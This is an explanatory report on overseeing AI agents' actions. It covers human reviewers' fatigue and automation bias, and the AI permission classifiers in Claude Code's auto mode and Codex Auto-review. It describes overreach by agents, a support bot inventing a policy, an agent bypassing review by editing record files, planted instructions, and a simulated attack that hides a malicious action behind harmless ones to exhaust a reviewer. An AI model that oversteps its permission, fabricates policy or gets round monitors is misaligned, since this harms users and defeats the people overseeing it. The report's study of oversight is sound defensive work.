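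Improvements in the agents may partly explain why reviewers approved more and commented less, since better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. Later changes were no smaller than earlier ones. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June. A reviewer's own experience also predicted approval much better than the date did.

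The comparison with human code is weaker than it looks, since approvals would also diverge if the agents' code had improved and human code hadn't. The finding about experience is more persuasive, because better agents should have won more approvals from newcomers and veterans alike. The study shows that reviewers approved more and wrote less, but it can't show that they missed more bad changes because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, it had no direct measure of code quality.

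A break may help a supervisor who is tired after reviewing 50 refunds, but it will do less for one who has learned over six months that the agent is usually right.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect a well-rested person on the first request of the day.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly broken, or defective in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and remained highly confident when they did. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Only misreading the evidence fits the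 strict definition of automation bias, because someone who never ran the right check had no contrary evidence to overlook.

In earlier interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues, 12 regular users of AI described how, in everyday work, they could keep prompting an agent and approving its steps while caring only whether the final result seemed to work. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". Others had decided that a low-stakes task wasn't worth checking, which is often reasonable.

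Most mistaken refunds produce no error message that would prompt the supervisor to look again. A payment to the wrong card, for example, goes through as smoothly as one to the right card.

Experienced developers take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they do much of their oversight before an agent starts, by restricting it and planning with it. But Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this research that developers also treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people agree with a recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own view. An approval screen that opens with the agent's conclusion makes anchoring more likely.

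Reviewers may not notice that they are missing bad actions. In Yan's simulated day of errands, participants reported feeling a similarly high level of control under all three permission systems, even though those who wrote their own rules let more overreach through.

### Rare errors

Yan's experiment is also useful because it took place outside coding. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach requests they saw, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers blocked, but still approved 96 of the 238. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since people can welcome a call they didn't ask for.

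In that simulation, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. That rarity may explain some of the gap between the two catch rates, but so may the plain-language descriptions, the shorter task and the milder errors. Comparing the studies can't show how much each factor contributed.

A warning sign is less convincing when bad actions are rare. Suppose the supervisor notices that a complaint reads like a template, and that such complaints are ten times as common among bad refunds as among good ones. If 7 in 18 refunds were bad, a refund with a templated complaint would have an 86 per cent chance of being bad. If only 1 in 100 were bad, the chance would be about 9 per cent, and she would correctly learn from experience that most templated complaints are genuine.

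She should still stop refunds for templated complaints. If a bad refund loses the shop $400 and a wrong rejection costs it $20, approving one of these refunds costs about $37 on average and rejecting it costs about $18. The best policy is therefore to hold refunds that are usually fine, which is hard to keep doing when ten out of eleven customers have good reason to be annoyed.

She also gets little practice at spotting bad refunds, and she may never find out when she misses one. If she handles 50 requests a day and 1 per cent are bad, she will see no bad ones on about three days in five (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6).

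### Requests that hide the action

Even a rested, sceptical and alert reviewer would miss the bad action in some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, and a few reports involved both problems.

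In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file, and the approval request showed a dense line of several chained commands. Short requests can be just as hard to understand. Approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains, even though the command looks routine. In the shop, the equivalent would be a request to "run end-of-day adjustments" that included 40 refunds without listing them.

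The reports came from bug trackers, forums, social media and similar places, where people seldom post about an approval prompt that worked, so the counts show how review fails but not how often. Many of the reports also involved a model mistake or a weak guardrail in the surrounding software.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds changes aside, lists the files added, altered or deleted, and lets the user accept or discard the changes together. It requires approval beforehand only for sensitive steps that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user than the ordinary set-up and matched its success rate. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes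 were still awaiting the user's decision, so a person could have rejected them, though the test doesn't show that a person would have spotted them. A company could treat draft emails and queued payments the same way, as long as none go out before the review.

The material behind a request can also mislead reviewers. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studies people supervising agents on manipulative websites and notes that earlier oversight research had neglected such sites. If a travel site preselects extra insurance, the agent may accept it and the reviewer may mistake it for part of the fare.

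### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer does the work may forget how to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less she knows about the situation when she has to take over after a failure. A supervisor who processed refunds by hand for five years can spot a dubious refund request that a successor who has only ever approved the agent's proposals might miss.

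There is still little evidence that this happens to people who review agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of deskilling among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty". None of this evidence measures how well people review an agent's actions. Skills also fade over months or years, so deskilling can't explain why testers did worse after 50 prompts.

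### A model of limited attention

If people become less attentive as they review more requests, sending them more could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a person. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the tired reviewer approves it.

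The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she catches a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of requests she has handled, C is her capacity, s is the reliability she loses with each request beyond it, and r_min is her minimum reliability. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything up to the 25th request. At the 35th she catches 80 per cent (1 − 0.02 × 10), at the 45th 60 per cent, and from the 65th onwards 20 per cent.

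Turan applied this to 125 proposed coding actions, of which 83 counted as dangerous, and tried every threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating everything lets 57 per cent of dangerous actions through, compared with 42 per cent at the best setting. The extra requests include some dangerous actions that the guard would have let run, but they also push other dangerous actions further down the queue, where the reviewer is more likely to approve them.

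Turan acknowledges that this shape follows from the assumptions. The model assumes that reviewers miss more as they tire, so tiring them is bound to worsen the results, and nobody fitted the slope or the floor to real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent early on. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula would give a miss rate of about 52 per cent under full escalation, so the reported 57 per cent probably reflects where they fell in the queue. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a much higher share than any shop would expect among its refunds.

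Under the same assumptions, an attacker in Turan's simulation can get a malicious action approved by hiding it behind a run of harmless ones. A cautious guard that escalates 88 per cent of routine actions turns 50 harmless ones into 44 requests. The malicious action arrives as the 45th, and the reviewer approves it 40 per cent of the time. With a guard that escalates only 26 per cent of routine actions, the attacker's success rate stays at zero until about 100 harmless actions have gone by. In the shop, a fraudster might send dozens of plausible complaints about damaged goods just before the false one.

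Turan limits the argument to judgements that are partly subjective and whose results emerge late. In bank fraud, a company eventually learns which cases were fraudulent and can compare the person's judgements with the software's directly. The same is true of many refunds. A company will find it much harder to settle whether an email to an angry customer had the right tone.

For a company, the model is most useful for correcting the earlier break-even formula. The cost of a review, c, should include both the supervisor's time and the attention the review takes away from later requests. A company can't know how much to add for lost attention until it measures how its own supervisor's catch rate changes over a shift.

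### Remedies for attention and workload

Mitchell and colleagues group possible remedies into six categories, drawing on research into automation, psychology and interface design. Few of the studies they cite tested people who approve AI agents' actions.

One approach is to make the reviewer think before she can approve. The supervisor might read the complaint and the returns policy and record her own decision before seeing the agent's proposal. That should weaken anchoring. At high-stakes moments, the screen could also prompt her to state the assumption her approval rests on. This is one of the better-supported ideas, since Zana Buçinca and two co-authors found in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike such systems. The extra effort also uses up attention, so a shop that required it for every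 refund could make fatigue worse.

Decision design means asking the reviewer less often and about better-chosen things. Software checks whatever needs no judgement, firm limits settle routine cases, and the reviewer receives related actions as one batch. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built gives this approach some practical support. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also cites several systems that performed better with a person involved than when the agent worked alone. Those results are evidence that people can help an agent finish its task, but not that they can catch a harmful action.

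A company can also watch for signs that a reviewer has stopped reviewing. Her decisions may get faster while her approval rate stays the same, or she may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which tests her attention more directly. They warn that all this is workplace surveillance and that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can simply wait 20 seconds before she clicks. Yu and colleagues propose a second look at long runs of approvals, but such runs are weak evidence of inattention when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of refunds are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 100 in a row more than a third of the time.

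Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to know which errors to expect and to notice when their own attention flags. They also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills. For example, the supervisor might process every refund herself one morning a week. This seems sensible, but they cite no trial in which it helped people who review agents catch more bad actions.

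Older research supports giving reviewers breaks, rotating them and shortening their shifts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2015 study of rest and vigilance, experiments from 1996 on people monitoring automated systems, and the US rules that limit pilots' hours. Yu and colleagues also favour rotation, so that no one person reviews too much of an agent's work. Anthropic's figures suggest that long unbroken sessions are unwise, but they don't show that 50 prompts is a safe limit for other work, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

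The remaining remedies concern the job itself. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 analysis of human oversight by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, argue that a reviewer needs the competence to judge the work, a reason to do it well, and no stake in approving it. Breaks and well-designed screens will do little if the shop pays its supervisor by the number of refunds she approves.

They advise combining several of these measures. Breaks, rotation and a separation of roles have an advantage over the others because they don't depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired. A useful next experiment would repeat Anthropic's test with shorter sessions or clearer requests and measure how much the catch rate rose.

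### Objections

One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step in a longer plan. They also cite people's own accounts of declining attention, and argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The accounts are weak evidence, because people who notice no decline have little reason to write about it. Yu and colleagues' study of reviewers is more relevant. As the reviewers gained experience, they approved more and commented less, which doesn't look like useful adaptation unless the code had improved.

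Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they say explanations can be wrong and can increase unwarranted trust, and that no screen removes the fatigue of a long session. Among the 290 file reports, clearer requests might have helped in the 31 cases where the prompt was uninformative, but they would not have directly helped in the 80 where the user had already switched the prompts off. People might leave prompts on, though, if they were fewer and easier to read.

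The last objection is that once developers have trained agents to do what people want, nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown agents to be that reliable, and that current rules require human oversight anyway. They add that the training itself may depend on good reviewers. Developers often train models on people's judgements of their output. If the shop used its supervisor's approvals to improve the refund agent, and she approved whatever sounded confident at the end of a long day, the agent would learn to sound confident.

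## AI systems as reviewers

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, replaces most permission prompts with the decisions of a second AI system. In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. OpenAI offers a similar setting, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. The published tests of both cover coding work, so they are only a rough guide to how an AI reviewer would handle refunds, emails or customer data.

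### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode applies its simplest checks first. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files without review, since neither changes anything. Permissions the user has already granted still apply, except those broad enough to let the agent run any code at all. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, on the reasoning that programmers keep old versions of their files and can inspect the changes later.

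The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. It is a language model whose instructions contain more than 20 default rules against things like deleting data irreversibly, sending it outside the company, switching off logs or interfering with other people's work. Its first pass is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding.

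After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user decides what to do. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends. In the shop, an agent that had picked the wrong card could look up the order again and propose the right one. The supervisor would hear about it only if the blocks continued.

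### Why the classifier does not see the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software strips out the agent's remarks because a persuasive agent could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. This could also happen through an honest mistake, such as when an agent misreads the returns policy and explains why the customer qualifies for $400.

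The software also removes the agent's tool results, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It caught less overreach when it also read the agent's remarks and the tool results. When it read only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

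The chosen arrangement has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A refund classifier would have the same trouble with an order number. The shop could solve this by giving the classifier the order record directly, as it does for the supervisor. Anthropic has since moved in this direction by having the software send the classifier the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

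### Auto mode's results

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of overreach, which employees had denied at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent because of sampling error alone. Auto mode also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

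The second check greatly reduces false alarms but lets more bad actions through. On its own, the fast filter missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreach, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. If the same rates applied to 10,000 refunds, 100 of them bad, the filter alone would miss about 7 bad refunds and block about 840 good ones.

| | Bad refunds stopped | Good refunds stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
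| Fast filter alone | 93 | 842 |
| Filter and second check | 83 | 40 |

If each wrong rejection costs $20 and each bad refund costs $400, the second check would save the shop about $16,000 in wrong rejections and cost it about $4,200 in extra bad refunds. The check would lose money if a bad action cost more than about 77 times as much as a wrong rejection, which could easily happen if an agent sent a customer list to a stranger. For such actions, the shop would do better to keep the cautious filter and have a person decide the cases it flags.

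By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. It had also added rules about which data may go where. After outside testers attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on their synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

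In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends AI review well beyond coding, but Anthropic notes that its published data are specifically for Claude Code.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, by default without internet access, and has to request approval only to go outside it. With Auto-review on, a second AI agent decides these requests instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI.

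| What happened | Actions out of 10,000 |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped for the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 reviewed actions, while Auto-review did so for only three. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the proportions depend on the work and on how tightly a company restricts the sandbox. The snapshot measures convenience. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions, or the 9,280 that nobody reviewed, were bad.

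The safety figures come from synthetic cases. Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of the overreach, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3 per cent of actions prompted by planted instructions in three kinds of attack, but only 90.2 per cent across every kind tested, including destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, but another company might judge their severity differently.

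Auto-review's reviewer sees more than auto mode's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where "job abc123" came from, but the extra text might also mislead it. Anthropic's experiments favoured showing its own classifier less, but that result may not hold for a different model that can look things up.

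Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer can still refuse the retry if company policy forbids the action.

OpenAI warns against treating any of this as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that both human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They add that the reviewer isn't a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, which could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

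### Whether two reviewers beat one

A company might keep its human reviewer and add an AI one, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. Anthropic's August 2026 study offers a test of this, because a person and the classifier each judged all 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937, including 800 that people approved. People blocked 143, only six of which the classifier allowed.

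| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the pair would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. The classifier alone stopped 89.0 per cent, so adding the person raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points. Adding the classifier to a person reviewing alone raises it by 76 points.

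In general, if the first reviewer catches a share d₁ of bad actions and the second catches a share e of those that the first missed, together they catch

d₁ + (1 − d₁) × e.

The second reviewer's ordinary catch rate can be used for e only if the two reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of a miss. If the errors were independent, people would have stopped about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped six, or 5.2 per cent. If each command counts as a separate trial, a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

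The errors were therefore correlated, and people tended to miss the same commands the classifier missed. Some dangerous commands may look ordinary to anyone who reads them. But people added little mainly because they caught few dangerous commands overall. The correlation explains only a small part of the poor result, since with independent errors the pair would have stopped about 953 commands instead of 943.

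If the classifier did as well on the shop's refunds, which nobody has tested, it would let through 11 of the 100 bad refunds in a batch of 10,000. A supervisor who then reviewed every remaining refund at $1 each, and did no better than the testers, would spend more than $9,000 to save about $230. A good first reviewer leaves so few bad refunds that even a perfect supervisor would save only $4,400, and the second review would be worth its cost only if the average refund exceeded about $900.

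The supervisor could instead review only the refunds that the classifier blocks and approve the good ones. This is risky, because people in the study approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If reviewers overruled the classifier that often, the catch rate would fall from 89 to 13 per cent. Reviewers would presumably look harder at a request marked as dangerous, but people in the study saw no such warning, so we can't tell from the study how much harder.

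### Whether the user's words cover the action

Anthropic found that in most cases of overreach that auto mode had missed, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

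A manager who tells the agent to "make this right for the customer" could mean a $400 refund, a new tank or an apology. If the agent proposes a refund, the card and amount may be correct even though the manager never agreed to a refund.

When an agent delegates part of a job to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from its user, even if the real user never authorized it. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the instruction before it is sent, while the classifier can still compare it with what the real user said.

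*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Jing's gate experiments, tests this judgement directly. It uses 50 scenarios in which the action stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is lawful while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Each scenario has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that approves everything or rejects everything gets half of them wrong.

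Eight AI reviewers judged 160 of these cases, half of them forbidden. Two made no mistakes, but one approved 58 of the 80 forbidden requests and another approved 72. The last was a filter for unsafe content, and a company that bought it to check permissions would get very little protection.

Jing and colleagues also found that an action can be blocked by a fault rather than a correct denial. In one arrangement, a small model let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but it denied only 22 of them. The software couldn't read its answers to the other 58 and blocked those actions by default. The same fault blocked most of the lawful requests, and only ten got through. When the researchers made the model answer in a fixed format, it still let through no forbidden requests, and 71 lawful ones succeeded. A shop that counted only bad refunds paid would have seen no difference between the two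 versions.

One study tested three models on 1,215 access requests governed by formal policies, 448 of which were forbidden. The weakest model wrongly approved 261. Adding a stronger model as a second reviewer prevented 260 of those errors and rejected only eight more lawful requests. But the stronger model alone also made only one wrong approval, and it approved 757 lawful requests, compared with 648 for the pair. Replacing the weak reviewer would therefore be better than keeping both.

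Adding a third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, to the stronger model eliminated the stronger model's only wrong approval but led to 171 more lawful requests being rejected. That tradeoff might be sensible for access to medical records, but it would not be for $30 store credits.

All of these cases included the evidence needed to decide whether the action was allowed, but an instruction like "Make this right for the customer" does not.

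### The 81 per cent miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode 128 requests designed to test the limits of a user's permission. The requests, some exact and others vague, were to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches of code, remove stored files or restart services. The systems also contained similar items the user had no right to touch. For example, a job with a nearly identical name might belong to a colleague.

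The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the user's permission. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes.

The 115 misses had two causes. In 51 of them, the classifier never saw the action, because auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder. The test systems kept their records of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the record instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool available to it, not trying to evade review.

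The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked (70.3 per cent) and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the permitted ones. Closing the gap in coverage would have sent the other 51 to the same classifier.

The classifier seemed more likely to flag sweeping actions than precise ones, though differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern. In the shop, it might flag 40 refunds sent at once but approve a single refund to the wrong customer.

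Across all 128 requests, auto mode slightly raised the share that the agent completed safely, from 29.7 to 32.8 per cent. The test used one agent model and ran each request once, in April 2026, before Anthropic's later changes. Another Claude model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

### Actions that hide their effects

A reviewer that knows exactly what an agent is allowed to do can still fail if it doesn't know what an action will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

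A language model that reviewed the full conversation let 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks end in harm. It also blocked 61.8 per cent of their safe twins, so a large part of its apparent skill was a tendency to block tasks whether or not they were dangerous. Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sealed environment, gave the model a short report of what had changed, and undid the changes if the model rejected them. Harm fell to 7.8 per cent, and the model blocked only 1.0 per cent of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm further, to 3.9 per cent, but it still blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins.

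Auto mode did poorly on these tasks, with 62.7 per cent ending in harm compared with 71.6 per cent without review. But Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so the result doesn't measure the version Anthropic ships. They also designed both the tasks and the remedy. The comparison between the twin cases is more convincing than the ranking of products, because no reviewer can tell apart two cases that look identical to it.

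A trial run works only when its effects stay inside the sealed environment, so it can't include sending an email. A payment system could still calculate a refund's effects without issuing it.

### Why the miss rates differ

| Source | Bad actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overreach | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
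| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier saw | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81.0% |

Most of the spread probably comes from how hard the cases were. Sending a password file to a stranger is wrong under almost any instructions, but cancelling a job is wrong only if the job belongs to someone else. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and say their figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent and does not contradict it.

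The tests also count different things. The 81.0 per cent includes actions that never reached the classifier, which matters to a company because an unreviewed mistake does as much harm as a misjudged one. The 52 real cases include only overreach that somebody noticed. If people and classifiers tend to miss the same things, unnoticed overreach would also be harder for the classifier to catch.

A company's miss rate will depend on its mix of clear-cut and ambiguous cases. If nine in ten of its bad actions were as clear-cut as those in the August study and the rest were as ambiguous as those Ji and colleagues tested, the classifier would miss about 17 per cent overall. If half were ambiguous, it would miss about 41 per cent.

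### What people can add

The best argument for AI reviewers is that their performance doesn't decline as a session goes on. In the August study, the classifier's catch rate stayed flat while the testers' fell. AI reviewers are also fast and cheap enough to check every action that reaches them. In one of the tests by Wu and colleagues, a decision typically took 3.2 seconds, and model fees were about two cents per task.

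Whether an AI reviewer is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. When it announced in August that auto mode would become the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

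In the August study, people stopped only six of the classifier's 116 misses, which gives little support to the argument for using human reviewers because they make different mistakes. However, those testers were judging commands in a project that wasn't theirs. The shop's supervisor may know from a phone call that the customer has already accepted a replacement machine, which the refund request wouldn't show. Her errors are more likely to differ from the classifier's if she has different information, and a company loses that advantage if it shows both the same screen.

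People can also decide what the agent is allowed to do. A classifier has to infer whether the manager's words covered a $400 refund, whereas the manager can say what they meant. A company could give an AI system limited authority, such as approving small discounts, but someone would still have to set the limits. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation of risky actions that may well be authorised, instead of blocking them. A question such as "Did you mean a full refund, or a new tank?" would be more useful than another request to approve or reject.

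If the classifier did most of the reviewing, the supervisor would also find it easier to do her job well. At the rates Anthropic reported in March, the classifier would block 123 of 10,000 refunds. About two-thirds of the requests she saw would then be bad, instead of one in a hundred, so she would have reason to expect bad ones. But she would never see the 17 bad refunds that the classifier approved, so the shop would need another way to find them.

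## Review of messages to customers

Software can check the amount, card and order number in a refund instruction against the shop's records. The email telling the customer about the refund is prose, and it can contain many claims and promises, few of which match a field in a database. A company therefore has to decide which of its agent's messages a person should read, and whether that should happen before or after the agent sends them.

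### Three designs

With draft review, the agent writes each reply and an employee sends it. With exception review, the agent sends most replies itself but holds listed types for review, such as replies that promise money, mention an injury or answer a legal threat. With sample review, the agent sends every reply and an employee reads some of them later.

| Design | Delay for the customer | Cost | Errors it can still stop |
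|---|---|---|---|
| Draft review | Every reply waits for an employee | One reading per reply | Any error the employee notices |
| Exception review | Only held replies wait | One reading per held reply | Errors the employee notices in held replies |
| Sample review | None | One reading per sampled reply | Repeats of an error that someone has found |

Exception review catches only the replies that match its list of rules. A rule that holds every reply containing the word "refund" will miss "we'll put the money back on your card". A language model could sort replies by meaning, but it would also make mistakes. Holding replies also helps when several customers report the same new problem, since the agent is unlikely to have a correct explanation yet.

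### Why fluent replies are hard to review

An error at Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, shows how ordinary an invented policy can look. Users found that switching between computers logged them out, and one of them wrote to customer support. In a reply quoted by eWeek, "Sam" wrote that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Fortune reported that no such policy existed and that Sam was a bot with no person behind it. The story spread among developers, and many customers cancelled. According to CX Network, Anysphere eventually said that the information was incorrect and blamed a hallucination, meaning that the model had presented something it made up as fact.

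A one-device limit is a believable rule for a software subscription, so a reviewer who judged the reply by how reasonable it sounded would probably have approved it. To catch the error, she would have had to check the actual terms or know that users were reporting a fault.

Promises of money are also hard to check from the message alone. "We'll refund your delivery charge too" may be right for one order and wrong for the next. Private details are as hard to check, because a stranger's address looks like the customer's own.

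Sometimes a reviewer also has to know who wrote the customer's message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which Tse and colleagues had GPT-4 reply to messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Some messages came from the patient and others from a proxy, such as a parent. GPT-4 correctly identified the proxy in 76 per cent of the proxies' messages. It disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A rate of half of 1 per cent would mean 50 disclosures in 10,000 replies, and a reviewer who assumed that the teenager would read the reply could see nothing wrong with including the teenager's medical details.

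### Checking a refund reply

Suppose the shop's agent drafts this reply to the customer with the cracked coffee machine:

> I'm sorry your coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank. You have 60 days to report damage, so we've refunded $400 to your Visa ending 4417. The money will arrive within 24 hours. You can keep the machine. We'll post your receipt to 18 Mill Lane.

The supervisor goes through it with a checklist, comparing each claim with the record that would confirm it.

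| Part of the draft | Where she looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| "60 days to report damage" | Returns policy | The limit is 30 days, though this customer is within it |
| "we've refunded $400 to your Visa" | Payment log | The amount and card are right, but the refund is still waiting for approval |
| "within 24 hours" | Payment provider's timetable | Refunds take three to five working days |
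| "You can keep the machine" | Returns policy | Customers have to send damaged machines back |
| "18 Mill Lane" | Customer's account | The address belongs to another customer with the same surname |
| No mention of safety | Customer's message | He asked whether he could use the machine in the meantime |

A real draft would rarely contain so many errors, but a reviewer who read only the draft could miss any of them. She would probably check the amount and the card number first, and because both are correct, the rest would look reliable. The unanswered safety question may be the hardest error to notice because it is an omission.

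She should decide on the refund before she sends the email, or she might tell the customer that the shop has paid it and then reject it. Once she approves the refund, the email can confirm the $400, give the right timetable, explain how to return the machine and tell him to stop using it.

Software can take over part of the review. It could insert the refund's status from the payment system, show the relevant policy paragraph beside the sentence that relies on it, and block any address that isn't on the customer's account. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the reply answers the customer's question.

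### The physicians' test

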